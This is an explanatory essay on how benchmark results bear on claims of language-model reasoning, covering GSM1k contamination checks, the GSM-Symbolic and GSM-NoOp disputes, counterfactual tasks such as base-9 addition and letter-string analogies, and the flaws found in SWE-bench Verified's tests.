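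In the models tested, training in one domain helped in some of the others but not all of them, which rules out both extremes. These results don't show that the training created a broader capacity. A model already trained on a great deal of mathematics and code may have skills it seldom uses, and reinforcement learning in a neighboring domain may make it use them more reliably. In that case, the earlier, lower scores understated what the model could do. Researchers could investigate this by giving a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning on mathematics many attempts at each programming problem. If it could already solve nearly all the problems that the trained copy solves, the reinforcement learning would mostly have made existing skills more dependable.

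## Mathematics: fresh problems, altered problems and open problems

A model's high score on a mathematics benchmark may not reflect an ability to reason mathematically. Researchers have tested whether it does by writing fresh problems like those in the benchmark and by altering existing ones. A third possible test is to give models problems that nobody has solved.

Much of the argument concerns GSM8K, a benchmark of school problems that OpenAI released in 2021. It has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, all of which need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In one, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. By mid-2024 the best models solved more than 95 percent of the test problems. But the problems had been on the web for three years by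 then, so some models had probably seen the answers.

### Fresh problems: GSM1k

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared models' GSM8K scores with their scores on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems kept private so that developers could not train on them.

The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. Zhang and colleagues estimated how many steps each GSM8K problem takes and asked human writers for new problems with the same mix of step counts. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with the requested number of steps, and nobody used a language model. A second person then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit. The new problems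 tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K, and large numbers are harder for models, so the researchers removed another 170 problems to make the answer sizes match.

They then checked how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8 percent of the time, when guessing would give 20 percent. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems, which suggests that GSM1k is, if anything, slightly easier. The models GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, did about equally well on both.

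The largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems in almost every size and version, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, including those in the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, scored about the same on both tests. With tests of this length, chance typically moves the gap between a model's two scores by 1 or 2 points, so it could explain many of the small drops but not the drop of 8 points.

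A model that has memorized a text should assign it an unusually high probability. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the probability that each model assigned to the GSM8K test problems, adjusted for length, and compared it with the model's drop in accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.36, so models that assigned the problems higher probabilities tended to drop more. But this relation accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation in ranks, and there were exceptions. Mixtral-8x22b and its instruction-tuned version had the lowest and highest probabilities of all the models, yet their drops were similar. The Llemma models' training data contained a few GSM8K problems, but their accuracy hardly dropped.

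Math-Shepherd, which assigned the test problems a fairly low probability, had one of the largest drops. Its developers trained it using a second model that grades each step of a solution. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training with this grader gave Math-Shepherd information about the correct solutions, even if the problems themselves were never in its training data.

Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k, whereas a system that had only stored answers would have scored close to zero. So memorization inflated some of these scores but does not explain most of the correct answers. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that Mistral kept test problems out of the training data for its largest model alone. They infer that sufficiently strong models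 learn to solve such problems whether or not they have seen the test.

This is good evidence that the leading models could solve new school problems in 2024. It is weaker evidence for mathematical reasoning in general, because GSM1k copies GSM8K's length, style and range of numbers. A model that could solve only short problems in which every number is needed would do equally well on both.

### Altered problems: GSM-Symbolic and GSM-NoOp

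*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested narrower descriptions of this kind by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates. The first row of the table below paraphrases one of those problems. The other rows are constructed examples of the changes, with numbers from the ranges the template allows.

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A boy has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, 62 toys in all. How many bouncy balls does he have? | 14 |
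| New name | Aisha has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, 62 toys in all. How many bouncy balls does she have? | 14 |
| New numbers | A boy has 64 building blocks, 37 stuffed animals, 52 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, 300 toys in all. How many bouncy balls does he have? | 147 |
| Irrelevant clause | The problem with new numbers, plus the remark that five of the blocks are a bit smaller than the rest | 147 |

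GSM-Symbolic consists of 50 tests, each containing all 100 problems with new names and numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues also wrote harder versions with one or two extra clauses that affect the answer, such as a discount on large bills. In GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. (Programmers call an instruction that does nothing a "no-op".) The table shows percentage scores for five of the 25 models they tested.

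| Model | Original 100 problems | GSM-Symbolic | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | GSM-NoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Most models scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on the original problems, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Adding irrelevant clauses caused the largest drops. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Some models did better on such questions when they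 were first shown eight solved variants of the same problem without the irrelevant clause, but others did not.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models could not reason logically and instead imitated solution steps from their training data. For instance, a model that subtracts whenever it reads "smaller" has learned a link between a word and an operation that happens to work on most school problems. Their results describe models from 2024, and other researchers have disputed what the drops in accuracy mean even for those models.

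### Sampling noise

A score based on 100 problems is imprecise. If a model solves each problem with probability p, its number of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(100 × p × (1 − p)), which is 3.2 for p = 0.88. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* accounts for this and reports that only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-Symbolic than on the original problems, while one did significantly better. Its combined analysis of seven separate model families found some evidence of a general decline, so noise probably does not explain the whole drop.

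The formula also explains why Mirzadeh and colleagues found that scores varied more from test to test as the problems got harder. The product p × (1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, so scores will spread out as accuracy falls from 90 percent toward 50 percent. The researchers took the wider spread as a sign that models were having trouble matching patterns, but it would occur however the models solved the problems.

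Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that most of the drops are significant by their own test. The two sides disagree over whether to treat the original score as exact. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88 on the original problems and averaged 82.1 on the 50 altered tests, with a standard deviation of 3.4 between tests. Mirzadeh and colleagues treat the 88 as exact and test whether the true average on altered tests could equal it. An average of 50 such tests has a standard error of only about 0.5 (3.4/√50), so the gap of 5.9 points is about 12 standard errors. The critics point out that the original score comes from just one set of 100 problems. If we treat that set as one more draw from the same source, 88 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which is not very unusual.

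The first approach suits a claim about those particular 100 problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues drew conclusions about reasoning, so the second approach, which suits a claim about school problems in general, seems more appropriate. They accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions.

Some templates are harder than others, so a better analysis compares each original problem with its own variants. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and made this comparison. They found a significant change for 8 of the 20. The other 12 may also have changed a little, because a small effect is easy to miss with only 100 original problems.

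### Harder arithmetic

The altered problems also required harder sums. The template for the toy problem sets the total between 100 and 500, so it could never have produced the original problem, which has 62 toys. The analysis on ICLR Blogposts measured how often two models add correctly and used the results to estimate their chance of getting all three calculations in this problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1 percent with the template's numbers and 86.6 percent with smaller numbers closer to the original. If other templates are similar, this 4.5-point difference would explain most of the model's 5.9-point drop. For Llama3-8B, the difference was only 0.8 points.

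Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They reported that two models, Gemma2-9B and Phi-3-medium, added numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly, and that the range of numbers had not increased much. However, Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in the altered problems were systematically larger. They measured a problem's numerical load by adding the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, which is roughly a count of digits. The original toy problem has a load of log 31 + log 8 + log 9 + log 62 = 5.1, and the version with new numbers in the table has a load of 7.6. After they adjusted for load, four of the eight significant changes were no longer significant.

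Długosz and colleagues also varied the prompt. The change in phi-2's accuracy disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the calculation, which suggests that its arithmetic was weak. The change in gemma-2b's accuracy disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt listed the known quantities before solving the problem, so that model may have had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which they found no explanation other than reliance on learned patterns.

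Whether an arithmetic error counts as a failure of reasoning depends on the capacity claimed. Getting the right answer to a word problem requires both turning the story into the right sequence of operations and carrying them out correctly. These are separate abilities, so an addition error is weak evidence about whether the model understood the problem.

Extra clauses also add calculations, and each calculation is another chance for error. This effect can be roughly estimated by assuming that a typical problem takes three steps, that each extra clause adds one, and that a model's success rate per step stays the same. Phi-3.5-mini's 82.1 percent on GSM-Symbolic would then imply a success rate of 93.6 percent per step, and it should solve 72 percent of the problems with two extra clauses. It solved only 44.8 percent. GPT-4o should have solved 92 percent and solved 88 percent. Accumulated errors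 would therefore explain about half of GPT-4o's decline but only about a quarter of Phi-3.5-mini's, so the smaller model seems to have had difficulty with longer problems beyond these accumulated errors.

### Ambiguous clauses and newer models

All 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp, and the drops were often very large. Neither noise nor arithmetic can explain these results. The main objection here is that the added clauses may be relevant. Someone who mentions that five of the kiwis were small might mean that those five should not count, since there is otherwise little reason to mention their size.

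*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests this objection on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Mirzadeh and colleagues had never released GSM-NoOp, so the test used a new set of 945 problems, with added clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 passed. On those problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

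In one clause that passed, four of the boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls. In one that failed, the same bags had held 8 kilograms each the previous season, which gives the reader two possible weights.

GPT-4o is the most informative of the three models, because the test used the version that was current when Mirzadeh and colleagues published their results. Its score fell from 94.9 to 63.1 percent in their study but hardly fell on the 117 filtered problems. This suggests that ambiguity caused much of GPT-4o's original drop.

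The filter may have made the test too easy, though. A clause that misleads one strong model into using it in the calculation may also mislead another into judging it relevant, and the filter would then remove exactly the problems that cause mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both judged the clauses, and one kept 36 percent while the other kept only 12 percent, although the drops were close to zero with either selection. Human judges who had not seen the models' answers would make the test more convincing.

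Some of the failures in 2024 are also hard to excuse as reasonable readings. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies that cost $291 at current prices, and the task is to find how much he should pay now. The problem also includes the fact that prices were 10 percent lower the year before, and o1-preview wrongly took 10 percent off and answered $261.90.

Several models from 2024 were easily misled by extra information, but GSM-NoOp made the problem look worse than it was because some of its added clauses were ambiguous. Newer models ignore clearly irrelevant clauses in school problems almost every time. The more recent evidence therefore does not support the claim that language models in general cannot reason through such problems. Altered school problems are now too easy to show much about the limits of current models' mathematical ability.

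### Stable averages and unstable items

Changing a test can alter a model's results on individual items without altering its average score. If its chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.7 on one item and falls from 0.5 to 0.3 on another, the average stays the same. GPT-4o scored 95.0 on the original problems and 94.9 on GSM-Symbolic, but these averages don't show whether it was equally reliable on each problem before and after the change.

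Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured both kinds of change with newer models and harder questions. Instead of school problems, they used four benchmarks of specialist knowledge, reasoning and factual recall. They placed long strings of meaningless made-up words before each question, which gives a model no reason to change its answer. Eight models answered every question 20 times without the strings and 20 times with them, and the researchers calculated two numbers for each model on each benchmark:

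net shift = the average change in success rate across items

item instability = the average size of the change across items, ignoring whether it was up or down

Reynolds summarizes the 32 resulting comparisons on a scale from 0 to 1. The median net shift, ignoring its sign, was 0.0068, and the median item instability was 0.0678. Part of the measured instability is noise, because a success rate estimated from 20 attempts varies somewhat between sets of attempts even when nothing has changed. After Zhang, Koyejo and Yang's correction for this noise, the median instability is about 0.04, still around six times the median net shift.

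Most of the instability came from a minority of items. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4's average fell by 2.1 points, but its success rate on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by 26 points. New calculation errors were the most common reason. When the researchers split each model's attempts into two halves, the same items tended to be affected in both, so the effects were real properties of the models. Yet items that the meaningless words made harder for one model were no more likely than others to become harder for another. A Rasch model cannot represent this because it assigns each item a single difficulty.

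Zhang, Koyejo and Yang obtained their main results with step-by-step reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level. Letting the models reason made them more stable. When GPT-4.1 worked through MMLU-Pro questions step by step, its corrected instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points. Additional reasoning did not completely remove the instability in any model they tried.

Given these results, a stable average is good evidence that a model will solve about the same share of similar questions under the new conditions, but weak evidence that it will be as reliable as before on any particular question. Someone who relies on a model for a single important calculation needs evidence of its reliability on individual questions, which requires repeated attempts at the same questions under both conditions.

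### Problems with no known answer

Open mathematical problems have no published solutions for a model to remember, so solving them rules out memorization, the most persistent rival explanation of benchmark success. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 such problems once each and solves 400, with proofs that a computer can check.

Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. This is a stricter standard than GSM8K's, which compares only the final number. A model can reach the right number by luck or through two errors that cancel out.

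If a model solved hundreds of problems that really were open, it could not have done so by recalling published solutions. A problem that specialists list as open may occasionally have a solution in an obscure paper, but this would not plausibly explain hundreds of successes. The model might well combine methods it had learned from published work, as human mathematicians do. This would still differ from remembering an answer, because the model would have to find a combination that worked for a problem nobody had solved.

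Such a result would also bear on the debate about GSM-Symbolic. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, and they require novelty to exclude memorized solutions and imitated steps. A correct proof of an open problem would clearly meet that definition, so it would show that the model that produced it can reason in this sense, though not that the smaller models of 2024 could.

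It would be much less clear how far this ability extended, because the same model could have a success rate much higher or lower than 10 percent on a different list of problems.

A single attempt per problem would also give little information about the other 90 percent. The model might have a 10 percent chance of success on every problem, independently on each attempt. After ten attempts per problem, it would have solved about 65 percent of them, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. Or it might always succeed on the same 10 percent and never on the rest, and further attempts would add nothing. Both cases have the same expected score after one attempt per problem. The truth would probably be somewhere between them, and repeated attempts at a random sample of the unsolved problems would give a rough estimate of its position.

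It would be even more useful to know how the problems left unsolved differ from those the model solved. The model may succeed mainly on problems that few experts have tried, that need only an unusual combination of known methods, or that have a short proof. Each of these descriptions could fit the successes, but they would predict different results on the next list of problems.

Before the model attempted any of the problems, mathematicians could record how long each has been open, how many papers address it, and how close existing methods come to solving it. They could then use these features to predict the model's success rate for each group of problems. If the predictions also held in fields they had not used to choose the features, that would be good evidence of a general capacity with known limits. We could not predict from a count of successes alone which problems the model will solve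 next.

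## Familiar tasks under changed rules

Someone who understands carrying can use it in base 9 as well as in base 10, because the procedure is the same. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to language models by taking tasks they already did well and changing one assumption behind each, while keeping the general procedure. This is a bigger change than altering the names and numbers in a school problem, which keeps the rules of arithmetic the same.

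In base 9, each column counts up to eight before carrying. Adding 46 and 37 takes two steps:

1. In the right column, 6 + 7 is thirteen, which is one nine and four left over. Write 4 and carry 1.
2. In the left column, 4 + 3 + 1 is eight. Write 8.

The answer is 84, whereas in base 10 it is 83. Wu and colleagues used only sums whose answers differ between the two bases, so a model that added in base 10 anyway would get every one wrong.

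They describe a task as a function:

y = f_w(x)

Here f is the task (adding), x is the input (a pair of numbers), y is the answer, and w stands for the conditions, including the base. A set of new problems such as GSM1k changes x but not w. Wu and colleagues changed w. They expected a model with a general procedure for adding to score about the same in both bases.

A low score could also mean that the model had not understood the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check to each task, a much simpler question whose answer also depends on the rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one, such as 50 after 48 or 31 after 30. For an imaginary version of the programming language Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0, they asked for the result of short expressions such as "qrstu"[4], which is "t" under the new rule and "u" in ordinary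 Python.

They tested four models on 11 tasks. The table shows GPT-4's percentage scores on seven of them, using a prompt to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule, score | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Working out a program's output | Lists start at 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
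| Completing a set in the card game SET | One matching rule reversed | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Drawing an object by writing code | Object upside down | 86.0 | 51.0 | 99.0 |
| Naming a note in a well-known melody | Keys other than C major | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Logical deduction | Premises that contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

Misunderstanding the changed rules explains little of these drops. If GPT-4 had misread the base on one sum in ten and otherwise added as well as usual, it would have scored about 88 percent in base 9. The chess result is even clearer, because GPT-4 always identified the starting positions of the knights and bishops correctly but still scored only 53.6 percent. Half of the 400 openings were legal, so that score is hardly distinguishable from guessing.

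GPT-4 still solved far more base-9 sums than a system that had only memorized base-10 answers could have. On most tasks, the models that did better under the usual rule also did better under the changed one. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model, and that ordinary benchmark scores remain informative.

The smaller drop in logical deduction may overstate what GPT-4 could do. The researchers made the premises false by replacing words, for example "dogs" with "headphones". A model could put "dogs" back, solve the familiar version and translate the answer, but no such substitution works for base-9 addition.

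### The dispute over letter strings

A similar test started an argument about reasoning by analogy. In a letter-string problem, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the task is to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 and 57 students many such problems, and GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types. It also did well on several other kinds of analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu concluded that GPT-3 seemed to have learned to reason by analogy without direct training.

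The ordinary alphabet is common on the web, so GPT-3 might have relied on familiar sequences. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested this with a shuffled alphabet, on which GPT-3 did much worse than people. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version with 263 people and three models. They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the new order with each problem. For example, if b and u swap places, v now follows b, so if c d e f changes to c d e g, then r s t b should change to r s t v.

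Some problems also required one or more generalizations, such as applying the change to numbers or to a reversed string. The table gives average percentage scores across the ordinary and altered alphabets.

| Generalizations required | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| One | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Two | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
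| Three | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

On the simplest problems, people's scores stayed roughly constant whatever the alphabet, while the models' scores fell, most of all with symbols. The harder problems are less informative because people also did badly on them. (GPT-3's score in the second row leaves out the symbol alphabets, which makes it look closer to people than it was.)

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that shuffled alphabets test something besides analogy. They argued that to solve the problems, a model must convert letters into positions in the new alphabet. That requires counting, which language models are known to do poorly. They therefore used Hodel and West's alphabet to compare GPT-4 with a version of it that could write and run code. Half of the problems involved moving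 one place along the alphabet, and the other half involved moving two.

GPT-4 without code did far worse than the 196 people who took the same test. With code, it solved 40 of 60 one-place problems and 30 of 60 two-place problems, which was statistically indistinguishable from the human results. It did about as well on a new, unpublished alphabet. Of its 50 errors, 23 (46 percent) followed a different but valid rule, such as swapping the second and fourth letters when the intended rule was to sort the letters. Lewis and Mitchell had found a similar share, 39 percent, among people's errors.

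Lewis and Mitchell answer that nobody has to know that b is the 21st letter to see that v comes after it. In their comprehension checks, GPT-4 without code always named the next letter in the altered alphabets correctly, and it got the previous letter right at least 97 percent of the time. So trouble finding the neighboring letter can't be the main difficulty in one-place problems. Counting is a more plausible obstacle in two-place problems, where a solver has to notice that the change skips a letter.

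The versions of GPT-4 with and without code also differed in more than the ability to count. The version without code was prompted to give only the answer, whereas the version with code usually reasoned at length before answering. Some of the improvement may have come from that reasoning. A third condition, with step-by-step reasoning but no code, would have separated the effect of reasoning from the effect of code.

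GPT-4 with a code interpreter solved many analogies in alphabets it could not have memorized, so similarity to its training data cannot fully explain its success. But the result applies to the model together with the interpreter, which Voudouris and colleagues would count as a different system from the model alone.

Another of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments is harder to attribute to counting. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had also used digit matrices, which are grids of numbers that follow a pattern, with one entry missing. The gap was always at the bottom right, and Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random position. People scored 71.5 percent on the original grids and 77.1 percent on the altered ones, while GPT-4 fell from 81.0 to 47.7 percent. GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine positions of a simple grid. Replacing the digits with symbols had little effect on its score (79.2 percent).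 The original format may have been easy for GPT-4 because the gap came at the end, so it only had to continue the text.

### Whether a changed rule is only a harder task

An objection to all these tests is that unfamiliar rules and implausible material make a task harder for people too. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues point out in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) that people reason more reliably when the content of a problem supports the correct inference. If we don't conclude from this that people cannot reason, we shouldn't conclude it about a model whose performance drops in a similar way.

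The objection is sometimes clearly right. A musician asked for the fifth note of a melody in an unusual key may recall it in the familiar key and then transpose it, which adds a step. If GPT-4 did this, and got the extra step right as often as it passed the comprehension check on musical scales, it should have scored about 61 percent in other keys, but it scored 44.9 percent. The estimate is rough because the score in the familiar key comes from only 56 questions, but the extra step would explain only a small part of the drop.

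The most direct control is to test people on the same items. Wu and colleagues did not do this, but suggested that people could adapt to the new rules given enough time. That is plausible, but it leaves unknown how much people's performance would drop. Lewis and Mitchell's results are stronger here, because people did as well on the simplest altered alphabets as on the ordinary one, and slightly better on the altered grids. Similarly, earlier research summarized in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) found that adults easily carry analogies into new domains, and that even children can when the domains have a similar structure.

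An item that is no harder for people may still be harder for a model for reasons unrelated to the capacity being tested, so human scores can't rule this out. Webb and colleagues make this point about counting, and compare the problem to testing young children or animals, who may fail because of an incidental demand of the test. Comprehension checks help if they include the suspected demand, and so does giving the model a tool that handles that demand. The tool must not also take over the capacity under test, as a base-9 calculator would in a test of base-9 addition.

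Another control compares two unfamiliar rules. Base 8 is at least as far from base 10 as base 9 is, and its arithmetic is not much easier. But programmers use base 8, so it is more common on the web. GPT-4 scored 60.2 percent in base 8 and 38.6 percent in base 9. It also did better in base 16, another base common in computing, than in base 11 (74.0 against 56.5 percent), although base 16 needs six extra digits and base 11 only one. GPT-4 would show this pattern if it relied on familiar material, but not if its scores depended only on difficulty.

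Solved examples in the prompt also affect performance. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 solved sums before asking it to solve new ones. The table shows its scores in percent.

| Solved examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 |

With examples, the gap between base 8 and base 10 disappeared, as did most of the gap between base 9 and base 10. GPT-4's first score in base 9 therefore greatly understated what it could do with a little help. It is less clear whether the examples taught it something new or prompted it to use a procedure it already had. After 16 examples, it still got more than one in ten base-9 sums wrong, compared with almost none in base 10, so its ability to add remained partly tied to the familiar base.

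These controls answer the objection for some of the tests. The altered grids and the simplest altered alphabets were not harder for people, and the differences between bases follow familiarity more closely than difficulty. There are no human scores for chess, SET and programming under changed rules, so we know that GPT-4 did much worse on them but not how much worse a person would do.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

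All these results come from models released by early 2024. Developers now offer reasoning models, many of which can run code. Since GPT-4 reached 88 percent in base 9 when given a few examples, a current leading model may well make almost no mistakes on such sums.

Later studies have found similar gaps on related tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and Xu (2025) replaced the digits in addition problems with arbitrary symbols, and accuracy fell to 7.5 percent or less. Explaining the rules in the prompt made performance worse. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose rules contradict real-world knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 74.8 to 41.2 percent, and the 3-billion-parameter model's fell from 64.2 to 36.0 percent.

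*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tests a more recent model, GPT-5.4-Mini, with questions about a database of real facts and about a version containing false ones. The model did equally well on both when a question required reading a single cell. With the false facts, it scored 10.13 points lower on questions that involved combining tables and 18.92 points lower on questions that required longer reasoning. The single-cell questions serve as a comprehension check, since they show that the model could answer with a false value from the table. It had difficulty keeping to the false values over several steps. Stronger models did better, but the gap did not disappear.

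The nearest evidence on analogies comes from puzzles in which the solver must work out how one colored grid turns into another. Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 talk, describes asking OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When their grids were correct, the models stated the intended rule about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for people. In the other cases, the stated rule was wrong or fitted the examples without using the concept the puzzle was about. A rule of the second kind is much like "grue", and a new grid on which it and the intended rule give different results would show which one the model was using.

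These studies show that changing the rules or facts still lowered some models' scores in 2025 and 2026. None of them repeated the base-9 sums, the chess openings or the letter strings on a leading reasoning model, so they do not show that the particular weaknesses found in GPT-4 persist.

### "What if" questions

Researchers also use "counterfactual" to describe questions about imaginary situations, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become popular. These questions measure how well a system reasons about such situations. A counterfactual test doesn't have to ask the system to imagine anything, so it works even on an object that can't answer questions, such as a metal spring.

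The same items can serve two purposes. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) uses sums in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 to measure a model's skill at counterfactual reasoning. Wu and colleagues used similar sums to check whether success in base 10 came from a general ability to add. A score of 60 percent in base 8 is a complete result for the first purpose but means little for the second without the base-10 score.

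Counterfactual reasoning is itself a capacity that models have to different degrees, and there are several ways to measure it. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of question about computer programs. Suppose a program adds a fixed number to its input. If we know the number is 7, we can easily predict the output for an input of 5. If we know only that an input of 3 produced 10, we must infer the 7 before we can work out what 5 would have produced. The reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were almost perfect on coding questions of the first kind but scored below 50 percent on the second.

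*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a consistency check. A model answers a question, answers it again with a changed premise, and answers it once more with the change undone. The first and last answers should agree. A model can pass even if both are wrong, because the check is meant to measure causal reasoning separately from accuracy. But the model usually produces all three answers in one piece of text, so it could also pass by copying its first answer.

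*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents the most ambitious of these measures, WhatIfBench. The benchmark has 220 questions about science, history and society that have no single correct answer. Another model, GPT-5.4, grades each answer in two ways. It breaks the answer into claims and calculates the share of causal links between them that the text clearly supports. It also scores the answer against criteria written for that question, such as whether it keeps to the imagined premise and covers the important mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two.

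GPT-5.5 ranked first of six models with 64.62 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. GLM-5.1 ranked last with 51.99. These scores are not percentages of correct answers. The first grade depends on whether an answer states its causal links clearly, and Wang and colleagues note that it is not a full judgment of whether those links hold in the real world. The grader also comes from the same developer as GPT-5.5, which may have helped that model.

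A score of 64.62 also does not show that the imaginary premises made the questions difficult, because the same model might do no better at explaining the effects of something that did happen, such as the spread of smartphones. To turn WhatIfBench into a counterfactual test, researchers could pair each question with one about a real event of similar complexity and grade both answers by the same criteria. A model with a general skill at causal explanation should score about the same on both, while one that mostly repeats published accounts should do much worse on the imaginary version.

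## A coding benchmark with its solutions in the training data

Altering the problems or changing the rules tests a model with the training it already has. We can also check a claim of capacity by keeping the problems the same and asking what the model would have scored with different training. This matters most for benchmarks whose answers are public, such as SWE-bench Verified, which was a standard measure of how well AI systems write software from 2024 to early 2026.

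### How SWE-bench Verified works

The items come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each is based on a reported fault that a developer fixed by submitting a code change along with tests. The AI system gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to fix the fault. Its edit is scored with two sets of tests that it never sees. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the fault is fixed. The second set passes both before and after the fix, and checks whether the edit has broken anything else. An item counts as solved only if every test passes.

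One item contains a bug report that Django, a web framework, allows usernames to end in a line break. Its developers had fixed this by changing the end of a search pattern.

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many items that nobody could reasonably solve. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers checked 1,699 of them, with three reviewing each. OpenAI discarded 68.3 percent, mostly because a correct fix could fail the tests or because the issue description was too vague, and kept 500 of the rest. GPT-4o's score rose from 16 percent on the original benchmark to 33.2 percent on the screened one.

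The benchmark used real faults in real software and needed no human graders, which is probably why people came to treat it as a measure of general coding ability. OpenAI used it to track whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous, and developers routinely reported scores on it when they released a model. But the reviewers estimated that only 45 of the 500 items would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it search files and run code. On a smaller version of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored from 2.7 to 28.3 percent with different scaffolds.

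### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9 percent, only 6 points higher than six months before. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 items that o3, by then an older model, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent, or 82 items:

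- In 49 items, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the report never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.
- In 26 items, the tests checked for things that the report did not ask for. One report described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.
- The other 7 items had miscellaneous problems.

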